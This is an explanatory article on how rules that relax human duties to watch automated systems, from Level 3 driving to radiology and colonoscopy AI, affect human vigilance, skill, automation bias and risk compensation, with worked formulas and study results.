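# How human oversight changes when rules relax human duties because automation is in control

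## What a duty to watch is, and how a rule can relax it

A duty to watch is a legal or official obligation to monitor a task, check its results, or be present while a machine performs it. Drivers, airline pilots, technicians who screen medical slides, and officials who sign off automated decisions all have one. As automation improves, lawmakers, regulators and companies sometimes relax the duty because a machine now does the work.

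Two drivers in the same traffic jam on a German motorway can have different duties. One has a system that steers and brakes, but must still watch the road the whole time. The other has a more capable system and may lawfully read a book or watch a film, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Germany's Road Traffic Act, which the legal publisher Haufe reprints in *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, still requires the second driver to stay ready and to take back control without delay when the car signals them to.

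This kind of change is a relaxation, meaning a change in a rule or its enforcement that reduces a duty to watch because automation is present. The remaining duty is whatever the person must still do afterwards. It is an open question whether people cut back only as much as the new rule allows or more, and whether the remaining duty still works when they watch less.

A duty to watch is a means to an end. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when something requires it, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On that definition, a person can be present, and even looking in the right direction, without overseeing anything. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar line for high-risk systems. Its Article 14, as *Doctrine as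 a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it, does not require a human to be present; it requires a human to be able to override the machine. (Those duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.)

### The levels of driving automation

Driving has the clearest vocabulary for this. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and three of them matter here.

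At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver must watch throughout. SAE International (2021) words this duty as "You must constantly supervise these support features" in its chart for the public. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under limited conditions. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. In *Levels of Automation*, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes the driver's role as "you drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "you ride" at Level 4.

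A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later. It also describes what the driver is supposed to do, which may differ from what the driver is doing, so a car does not become Level 3 because its owner treats it that way. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that a driver who stops monitoring the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

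The line between Level 2 and Level 3 also matters legally outside Germany. *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft Chinese traffic law that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that happen while an automated driving function is active. Drivers with only Level 2 assistance would remain responsible for their own violations.

### Five kinds of relaxation

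Outside driving there is no agreed scale, but most relaxations fall into one of five kinds:

- Permission to look away, as for the Level 3 driver with the book.
- Fewer people on the task, as when an airliner flies with two pilots where it once needed three.
- More cases per person, as when a laboratory technician may screen more Pap smear slides in a day because a machine has sorted them first.
- Human review only of a sample or on appeal, as when a platform removes posts automatically and a person looks only if the author objects.
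- No human duty at all, as in a driverless taxi. The US Department of Transportation has gone as far as proposing to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

Rules that relax a duty to watch affect the remaining person in different ways. Permission to look away keeps the same person in place but gives them less to do. Cutting a crew may leave the remaining pilot's duties unchanged, but it removes the colleague who would have noticed a slip. A higher caseload keeps a human check on every slide but leaves less time for each. When humans review decisions only on appeal, they never see most of them.

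Writers on AI governance use a rougher version of the same scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. If people review decisions only on appeal instead of approving each one, they are no longer in the loop in this sense, even if the organisation employs as many reviewers as before.

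All five can come about through a change in the law. A company can also enforce an unchanged law less strictly, which is easy to confuse with a legal change. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. In December 2025 a user asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, whether drivers could text while using the latest version, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every US state at the time (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). The law had not changed; Musk was offering looser enforcement by the car. Nearly a year later, Tesla's fine print still required the 93-year-old driver in one of its advertisements to watch the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*).

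If drivers text more after a software update like that, they are breaking a rule that never changed. We can learn about the effect of weaker enforcement from their behaviour, but much less about what people do when the law gives them permission.

### Oversight erosion

Oversight erosion occurs when the oversight people actually perform falls below the level that the relaxed rule still requires or assumes. A Level 3 driver who falls asleep is an example, because a sleeping person cannot take over without delay, but a driver who reads is not, because the law was meant to allow reading. Where only enforcement has loosened, erosion is still measured against the written duty.

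The words "or assumes" are there because rules often rely on behaviour they don't state. A rule that raises the number of slides a technician may screen assumes that each slide still gets a proper look. If some slides don't, oversight has eroded even though nobody has exceeded the limit.

To show erosion, a study also has to show that attention fell. A driver who glances at a phone at Level 3 may have done the same in an ordinary car. The study therefore needs to measure what people did before the duty was relaxed, or what similar people do under the full duty.

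### Counting the failures that get through

Erosion is also different from a fall in safety, because safety depends on the machine as well as on the person watching it. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a self-driving test car and its human supervisor as one combined system. The failures that other road users experience then include the machine's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with them:

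uncaught failures = failure rate × (1 − share caught by the human)

If a machine fails 10 times in 10,000 trips and a human catches 90% of the failures, one failure gets through. If a machine that is five times better replaces it, there are only two failures in 10,000 trips. But if the human, with less to do, now catches only 30% of them, an average of 1.4 failures get through (2 × 0.7), which is worse than before. The human would have to catch 50% to break even.

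The same arithmetic separates the reduction a rule intends from the erosion that may follow it. Suppose the regulator who relaxed the rule expected the catch rate to fall from 90% to 60%:

| Machine failures per 10,000 trips | Share caught by the human | Uncaught failures per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original machine) | 90% | 1.0 |
| 2 (five times better) | 60%, as the regulator expected | 0.8 |
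| 2 (five times better) | 50%, the break-even point | 1.0 |
| 2 (five times better) | 30% | 1.4 |
| 1 (ten times better) | 30% | 0.7 |

The drop from 90% to 60% is the intended reduction, and it would have been worthwhile. If people watch less than the regulator expected and the rate falls to 30%, the further drop from 60% to 30% is erosion. With the machine that is five times better, that erosion makes the relaxation a mistake. With the machine that is ten times better, travel is still safer than it was at the start, despite the same erosion. A regulator therefore can't conclude that the relaxation did harm just because people have stopped watching, or that people are still watching just because the safety record is good.

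More generally, if the human used to catch a share *c* and the machine becomes *k* times better, the break-even share is 1 − *k*(1 − *c*). The better the old oversight was, the more the machine has to improve before this share falls to zero and nobody needs to watch. If the human caught 90%, the machine has to become ten times better. If the human caught half, twice as good is enough.

This simple formula leaves out, among other things, that its two terms do not change independently. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests that the errors of car and driver should be roughly independent from moment to moment, but that drivers grow more complacent as the car improves. Koopman and Osyk go further and argue that a maturing system makes the supervisor's job harder. So nobody can work out the benefit of a better machine by assuming the catch rate stays the same.

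The catch rate also depends on the mix of failures. If an upgrade removes the obvious failures and leaves the subtle ones, the catch rate will drop even if the human watches just as carefully. A fall from 90% to 30% is therefore consistent with erosion, but does not prove it.

The formula also counts every failure equally, leaves out the mistakes people make when they intervene unnecessarily, and adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that total risk can fall while some of it shifts onto people who were safer before.

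### The argument that relaxation erodes oversight

The worry about relaxed duties is usually put loosely, as a feeling that people will "switch off". Set out in steps, it has four premises:

1. People use the permission that the relaxation gives them.
2. Their disengagement spreads beyond what the rule permits.
3. A disengaged person cannot perform the remaining duty.
4. No other safeguard fills the gap.

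Therefore oversight falls further than the rule intended.

Each premise is a factual claim that could be false, and it may well be true in one field and false in another.

The claim that people use the permission needs testing because it could be false. Evidence against it would be drivers who are allowed to look away but mostly keep watching, or permissions that hardly anyone takes up. The German Level 3 cars hint at the second possibility. BMW dropped the option from its revised 7 Series in 2026, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, and Mercedes had already dropped it from the S-Class, heise online reported. But weak sales don't show how the few buyers behaved, and those buyers may have read in their cars every day.

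The claim that disengagement spreads would be wrong if people stayed within the limits, for example if Level 3 drivers read but did not sleep, or if technicians with a higher slide limit still examined each slide as closely as before. The limits are easy to misunderstand. According to a picture caption in Schwarzer's *Autonomous driving in Germany*, an article on what the German rules allow, the driver of a Level 3 Mercedes may "read or sleep" provided they can take over within a certain time. Sleep is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that the driver stay ready throughout.

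People also disengage when no rule permits it. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after footage showed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. Without a total number of drivers to compare it with, that count cannot show how common this is, but American law had given those drivers no permission to look away. If automation alone is enough to make people drift off, a relaxed rule may be blamed for disengagement that would have happened anyway. Evidence that the rule matters would be a difference between people who have the permission and people who use similar automation without it.

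Whether a disengaged person can still perform the remaining duty depends on how much time the task allows. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs: causal power (the means to change what happens), epistemic access (a good enough grasp of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A driver looking up from a book can steer and presumably wants to avoid a crash, but needs time to grasp the situation again. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a drive can go from safe to fatal in a few seconds, or perhaps ten, while a supervisor who has stopped paying attention can easily need tens of seconds to recover. Someone reviewing an appeal against a deleted post has no such deadline. The premise that disengaged people can't step in correctly and in time would fail wherever trials with realistic failures showed that they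 do.

This premise also matters more than its place in the list suggests. If reading, which the rule allows, is enough to ruin a takeover, then oversight falls below what the rule assumes even when every driver obeys it. The fault would be in the rule, because it would require something people cannot do.

Finally, another safeguard may catch what the disengaged person misses. If a Level 3 driver ignores a takeover request, the car itself may fall back on a measure such as stopping in its lane, according to the international version of SAE's standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. That is safer than carrying on blindly, though a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) analyses remote supervisors who look after many automated cars merging into traffic.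 In its mathematical model, cooperation between cars makes supervision more reliable by orders of magnitude, and fewer supervisors are needed per car as more automated cars join the road. An organisation can also watch the system as a whole, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Developers look for faults across many cases and retrain or redesign the machine, without checking each output as it appears. To refute the premise, a safeguard of this kind would have to catch the particular failures that the disengaged person now misses, and do so before they cause harm. A monthly audit can reveal that a moderation system is deleting the wrong posts, but it comes too late for a driver who has four seconds left to react.

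## Why attention and skill fade when automation rarely fails

During the Second World War, Allied aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar screens for German U-boats. They were thoroughly trained and had every reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies. Nobody had relaxed their duty to watch. Such limits on attention apply under any rule, so anyone who blames a relaxed rule for poor watching has to account for them first.

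### The vigilance decrement

The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built the Clock Test as a stand-in for the radar screen. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Volunteers watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that.

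Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the decline in detecting rare signals as time spent watching increases. Most of the volunteers' decline came early, and then it levelled off. At the end of two hours they were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals.

The Clock Test involved no automation, but it is relevant here because automation turns people who did a task into people who watch it. Drivers who steer get constant feedback from the car, and their mistakes show up at once. When they only supervise the steering, their position is closer to that of the volunteer watching the dial.

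### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argues that people who only watch a machine and take over when it fails become bad at both tasks. The paper is about process plants such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the cockpit. Operators are usually left with these two tasks because engineers who think of them as unreliable automate as much of the job as they can.

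Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and concludes that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". Mackworth's Clock Test does not support so strong a claim, because the volunteers still caught many of the signals. But if a rule depends on people catching 90% of failures, a fall to 75% is still a serious problem.

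Alarms don't solve the problem of fading attention, because somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring a written log doesn't solve it either, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator can't check each decision as it happens if the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer was put in charge because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge the results against.

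Taking over needs manual skill, which deteriorates without use. Bainbridge points to studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators do it smoothly, with few actions, while novices overshoot and make the process swing around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a novice. This loss of skill matters more because people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal.

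People also forget knowledge they don't use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't easily replace that experience. The operators of the early 1980s had mostly run their plants by hand before the automation arrived. Bainbridge reports a worry that the new systems depended on the skills gained that way, and that later generations of operators would not have them.

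An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time for this and acts on minimal information.

The most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. When a system almost never fails, its operators don't get the practice that comes from handling alarms all day, so they have to get it outside their routine work.

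Bainbridge limits the argument according to how much time the operator has to respond. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is feasible. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. In cases between these two, well-practised emergency routines can give the operator more time. The argument therefore applies mainly to arrangements that expect an unpractised person to make a fast, skilled rescue, and much less to those where a person can stop the machine with little loss and think.

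The argument also assumes that people settle into the passive role, which not all of them do. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. This is only one anecdote, but it shows operators doing more than their job required.

### When the watcher has other work to do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Forty people used a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes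 for the others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected its failures much less well than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant.

That last result seems to conflict with Mackworth's, whose volunteers also had nothing else to do but still got worse. The signals probably explain much of the difference. Mackworth's double jump of the pointer was over in an instant, whereas a faulty gauge in the flight simulation stayed visible for up to ten seconds, according to a later description of the same set-up. People with nothing else to look at were therefore unlikely to miss the fault, but people who were busy steering could still overlook it.

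Mackworth's volunteers missed signals even though they were looking at the dial, while participants in the flight simulation had to divide their attention and gave too little of it to the gauges. These two problems are hard for rule writers to solve together, because extra tasks that relieve the boredom of watching also take attention away from it.

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with 24 participants and an eye tracker, and they analyse the results in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability the automation corrected 14 of them (87.5%), leaving two for the participant to catch. At low reliability it corrected nine (56.25%) and left seven.

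In the replication, people whose automation had constant high reliability again detected the smallest share of failures. The eye tracker showed that they also looked at the gauges less often than people whose automation had constant low or variable reliability. In 1993 the contrast was between constant and variable reliability, but in the replication people with constant low reliability also detected a larger share of failures than those with constant high reliability. This suggests that people look away when reliability is both constant and high, and that constancy alone isn't enough.

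### Automation complacency and automation bias

People often confuse automation complacency with automation bias, two common terms in this literature. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag, despite having evidence to the contrary.

Suppose software labels a Pap smear slide normal. A technician who barely glances at the slide, when the software's error rate calls for a proper look, is complacent. A technician who examines it, sees abnormal cells and still accepts the label shows automation bias. The distinction matters for remedies because more time per slide might help the first technician but probably not the second, who had already seen the abnormal cells.

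Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat them as different expressions of related processes, with attention central to both. They conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If so, adding a second person or a warning in the manual is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

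### How often should anyone check a reliable machine?

Complacency means checking automation less than its failure rate warrants. Without that standard, the word just means that somebody missed something. In a passage from 2000 that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. According to Bagheri and Jamieson, they also argued that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying what optimal checking would be. Even an optimal checker misses some failures, because nobody can look everywhere at once.

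Accident investigators often use the word "complacency" without such a standard. British rail investigators reviewed track worker accidents and incidents going back to 2005 and classified 75% as involving "complacency and over familiarity", according to Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy. Because the label covers so many cases, it isn't much help in deciding what to change.

A small worked example shows what a standard could look like. Suppose a machine fails once every 100 hours on average. Each check costs $1 of somebody's time, and a failure does $200 of damage for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the person checks every *T* hours, an average failure goes unnoticed for half of that interval, so:

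cost per hour = 1/*T* + (1/100) × 200 × *T*/2 = 1/*T* + *T*

This is lowest when *T* is 1, so the person should check once an hour. In general, if a check costs *c*, failures occur at a rate of *λ* per hour and each does damage *h* per hour, the best interval is:

*T* = √(2*c*/*λh*)

If a machine four times as reliable replaces the old one, the best interval doubles to two hours, because it grows with the square root of reliability.

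| Machine | Person checks | Cost of checking per hour | Damage from unnoticed failures per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 100 hours | Every hour (optimal) | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Fails once in 400 hours | Every hour, as before | $1.00 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| Fails once in 400 hours | Every 2 hours (optimal) | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Fails once in 400 hours | Every 4 hours | $0.25 | $1.00 | $1.25 |

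A person who checks the better machine half as often is doing the right thing. Each failure now lasts twice as long before they notice it, so an investigator who looks at a single incident might well call them complacent. Only the person who checks every four hours is complacent, because failures then do as much damage as they did with the old machine, and the only benefit of the improvement is less checking.

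The person who still checks every hour is too sceptical by this standard, but the public may not object. The watcher or the employer bears the burden of checking, while other people may suffer the damage. If the hourly damage figure leaves out harm to pedestrians or patients, the interval calculated as optimal will be too long. So a regulator can accept Moray and Inagaki's logic and still require more checking than an operator would choose.

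The square-root relationship also holds only if failures last until somebody finds them, and some don't. In the flight simulation, participants had ten seconds to catch a faulty gauge. If a quick glance every ten seconds catches every failure, a glance every 20 seconds catches only half, however reliable the machine is. But when the machine is more reliable, fewer glances find a failure. Someone who glances every ten seconds finds one about every nine glances if there are seven failures in ten minutes, and one every 30 glances if there are two.

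Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how often people should look at the gauges, assuming that they could look at one of the three tasks per second and that all three mattered equally. The best interval was 4.3 seconds, and it was nearly the same at both levels of reliability. People with highly reliable automation looked less often than that, which supports the charge of complacency.

But these participants' monitoring got worse over the first three blocks and then improved, and by the eighth block they were watching about as efficiently as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to grow as people get used to a reliable machine. Even so, the participants' detection rate stayed low. Perhaps they were looking at the gauges without taking them in, like the operators who log numbers without noticing them. With only two failures per block, though,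 a single miss halves that block's score.

Another difficulty is that the model used as the standard scores the percentage of failures missed, so missing two out of two counts as much as missing seven out of seven. This largely guarantees that reliability won't affect the optimum. If each missed failure carried the same penalty, people with the reliable machine would have had less reason to look at the gauges and more reason to attend to steering and fuel. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that looking was less rewarding for this group. Whether these people were complacent therefore depends on how missed failures are scored, which eye-tracking data cannot settle.

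People look less at a machine that rarely fails, and this finding holds whichever side of the dispute is right.

 The dispute is about whether they are wrong to.

### Following wrong advice

Mammography offers a direct test of automation bias because radiologists who get advice from an AI system can also see the image. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

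Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the three experience groups performed almost the same, so a hospital that assessed its staff only on cases the AI got right would be unable to tell who could catch its mistakes.

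These figures overstate the effect of bad advice on its own. Both columns come from readings with a suggestion, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Measuring the harm separately would require readings of the same images without a suggestion. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of clinical systems, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

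*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. For scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings that rated the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers deserves some caution, but experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment.

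Both experiments concern advice that was plainly wrong, but a machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The test set contained far more AI errors than a normal clinic would see. Even so, this result is more worrying for human oversight than those of the two experiments, because readers are there to catch what the AI misses, and the same readers did so less often when they had the AI.

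Parasuraman and Manzey's view is that training doesn't prevent automation bias, and one trial that Sánchez reviews fits this. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received none. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

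Wrong advice from people can also cause this problem. In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human expert. It harmed their accuracy to a similar extent whichever source was named. Replacing an AI's advice with a senior colleague's would not have removed the bias, and teams working without AI are also subject to it.

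### Skills that go unused

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's claims about skill, since they spend most of a flight supervising automation but must still be able to fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked what they were thinking about.

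The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

The results for this group supported the claim about knowledge and awareness but gave little support to the claim about manual skill. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. The researchers found this correlation among 16 pilots and did not follow them over time. It still suggests that attention and skill are connected, perhaps because pilots who keep thinking about the flight while the autopilot is on get a kind of practice.

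A year earlier, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had raised the same concern in a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. Its analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and it warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The FAA encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when workload was low. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. If Casner and colleagues are right, however, hand-flying with the map display still on would exercise the skill that fades least.

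The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors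 they had measured.

The weakness is the before-and-after design. Sánchez points out that a trend over time, the season or a change in the mix of patients could have caused some or all of the drop. The patient mix is a particular concern because, once a centre has AI, the people it still examines without AI may differ from those it examined before, and an adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. A comparison group of endoscopists who never received AI, followed over the same months, would have helped a great deal.

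Even if the drop is real, it may be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. A doctor who is used to a machine marking growths might search less carefully when it's off, but could return to the old standard as soon as somebody pointed this out. Lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Three months of data cannot show which explanation is right, or whether the effect lasts.

Sánchez found direct evidence of this kind in only one study, the Polish one. There is now at least one other attempt to measure it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) sets up a prospective trial with doctors at different levels of experience. It is right to examine both learning and deskilling, since an AI that marks growths might teach beginners what to look for while making experts less careful.

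The possible loss also has to be weighed against the benefit when doctors use AI. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another with 1,058 patients, from 20.3% to 29.1%. If doctors lose 6 percentage points without AI and gain 9 to 14 with it, overall detection rises as long as they use it in more than about 30 to 40% of examinations. This rough calculation mixes different countries and patients. It also counts every detection as equally valuable, although *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that AI led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, many of which may not have needed removal.

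However, the doctor is also the safeguard when the AI misses a growth or is unavailable. That safeguard can weaken even as more adenomas are found in total, just as the number of uncaught failures can fall while people catch a smaller share of the failures that occur.

### Compare with how people actually watched

The evidence above suggests that few people watched continuously and stepped in competently, as the written duty usually requires, even before the rules were relaxed. A regulator should therefore compare a relaxed rule with how people actually behaved under the stricter one, rather than with the written duty.

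The measured effect of relaxing human duties depends on how well people are assumed to have been watching before. In the earlier example, the new machine failed one-fifth as often, but the catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, so uncaught failures rose 40%, from 1 to 1.4 per 10,000 trips. But suppose people had really been catching only half of the old machine's 10 failures, rather than the assumed 90%. Five failures would have been getting through before the change, and the fall to 1.4 would be a 72% reduction.

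A company could abuse this argument by citing inattentive staff as proof that their duty was worthless, when it had done nothing to help them perform it. Poor watching is sometimes a reason to fix the task, with shorter watches, better alarms or regular practice, and a regulator should ask what those changes would achieve before dropping the duty. Relaxing the duty could also do further harm even where attention is already poor. Drivers who lose attention when they are required to watch may lose more of it once they are allowed to stop watching, but studies of driver behaviour have to establish whether they do.

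Attention can fall within half an hour, but skill and knowledge may take years to fade. People who learned a job by doing it carry that experience into their new role as monitors, and a trial in the first few months after rules are relaxed will mostly involve such people. Its results may not hold for their successors, who will have learned the job with the machine already doing most of it.

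## Risk compensation and what the evidence shows

Mackworth's volunteers missed signals unintentionally, but people can also take more risk on purpose because they feel protected. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a driver whose car steers itself may pick up a phone.

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel better protected, which offsets part or all of a safety gain. To show it, a study needs evidence that people began taking more risks and that they did so because of the protection. Someone who speeds in a new car with airbags, but sped just as much in their old car without them, is not compensating.

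Automation complacency is a failure to check the automation. A driver who doesn't notice that the lane-centring system has switched off may be complacent without wanting to take a risk. A driver who knows the system can fail but texts anyway, thinking a crash unlikely, is compensating. The two look much the same on video because both have their eyes off the road.

A Level 3 driver who reads a book is not showing risk compensation or oversight erosion, because the rule allows reading. If the driver starts taking naps because the car has never needed help, that is an example of both.

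The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982) argues that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this level to the setting on a thermostat. If a new device makes driving less risky than this, the theory predicts that people will drive less carefully until the risk is back where it was. Likewise, smokers given a cigarette half as deadly would smoke twice as many. On this theory, engineering can't reduce accidents for long unless people also come to accept less risk, for example because they are rewarded for accident-free work.

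### How much behaviour has to change

Suppose a device cuts the risk in each dangerous situation by a share *g*, and people respond by getting into such situations more often, by a share *b*. Then:

net risk = (1 − *g*) × (1 + *b*)

If the engineering gain is 20% and risky behaviour rises by 10%, net risk is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of its original level, a fall of 12%. The riskier behaviour offsets 8 of the 20 percentage points. To cancel an engineering gain of *g* completely, risky behaviour would have to rise by *g*/(1 − *g*), which is 25% here.

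The change in behaviour required to cancel a safety gain grows quickly with the size of the gain. If a device halves the risk, risky behaviour must double to cancel the benefit. In the earlier example of a machine that became five times better, the share of failures that the human missed had to rise fivefold, from 10% to 50%, before the benefit disappeared.

Who receives the protection also matters. A seat belt protects the person wearing it, but a pedestrian gets only the change in driving:

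| Rise in risky driving | Change in risk to the belted driver (20% gain) | Change in risk to a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20% | None |
| 10% | −12% | +10% |
| 25% | None | +25% |
| 40% | +12% | +40% |

Partial compensation can therefore leave the driver safer but other people worse off than before. This is why economists looking for compensation usually count deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. The device doesn't protect them directly, so a rise in their deaths is a sign that driving has changed.

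### Peltzman and the critics

The economist Sam Peltzman started the modern argument by studying US car safety rules. The finding he stated most confidently, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which would mean that riskier driving fully offset the rules' safety gains. The abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) makes the more cautious claim that the evidence is broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

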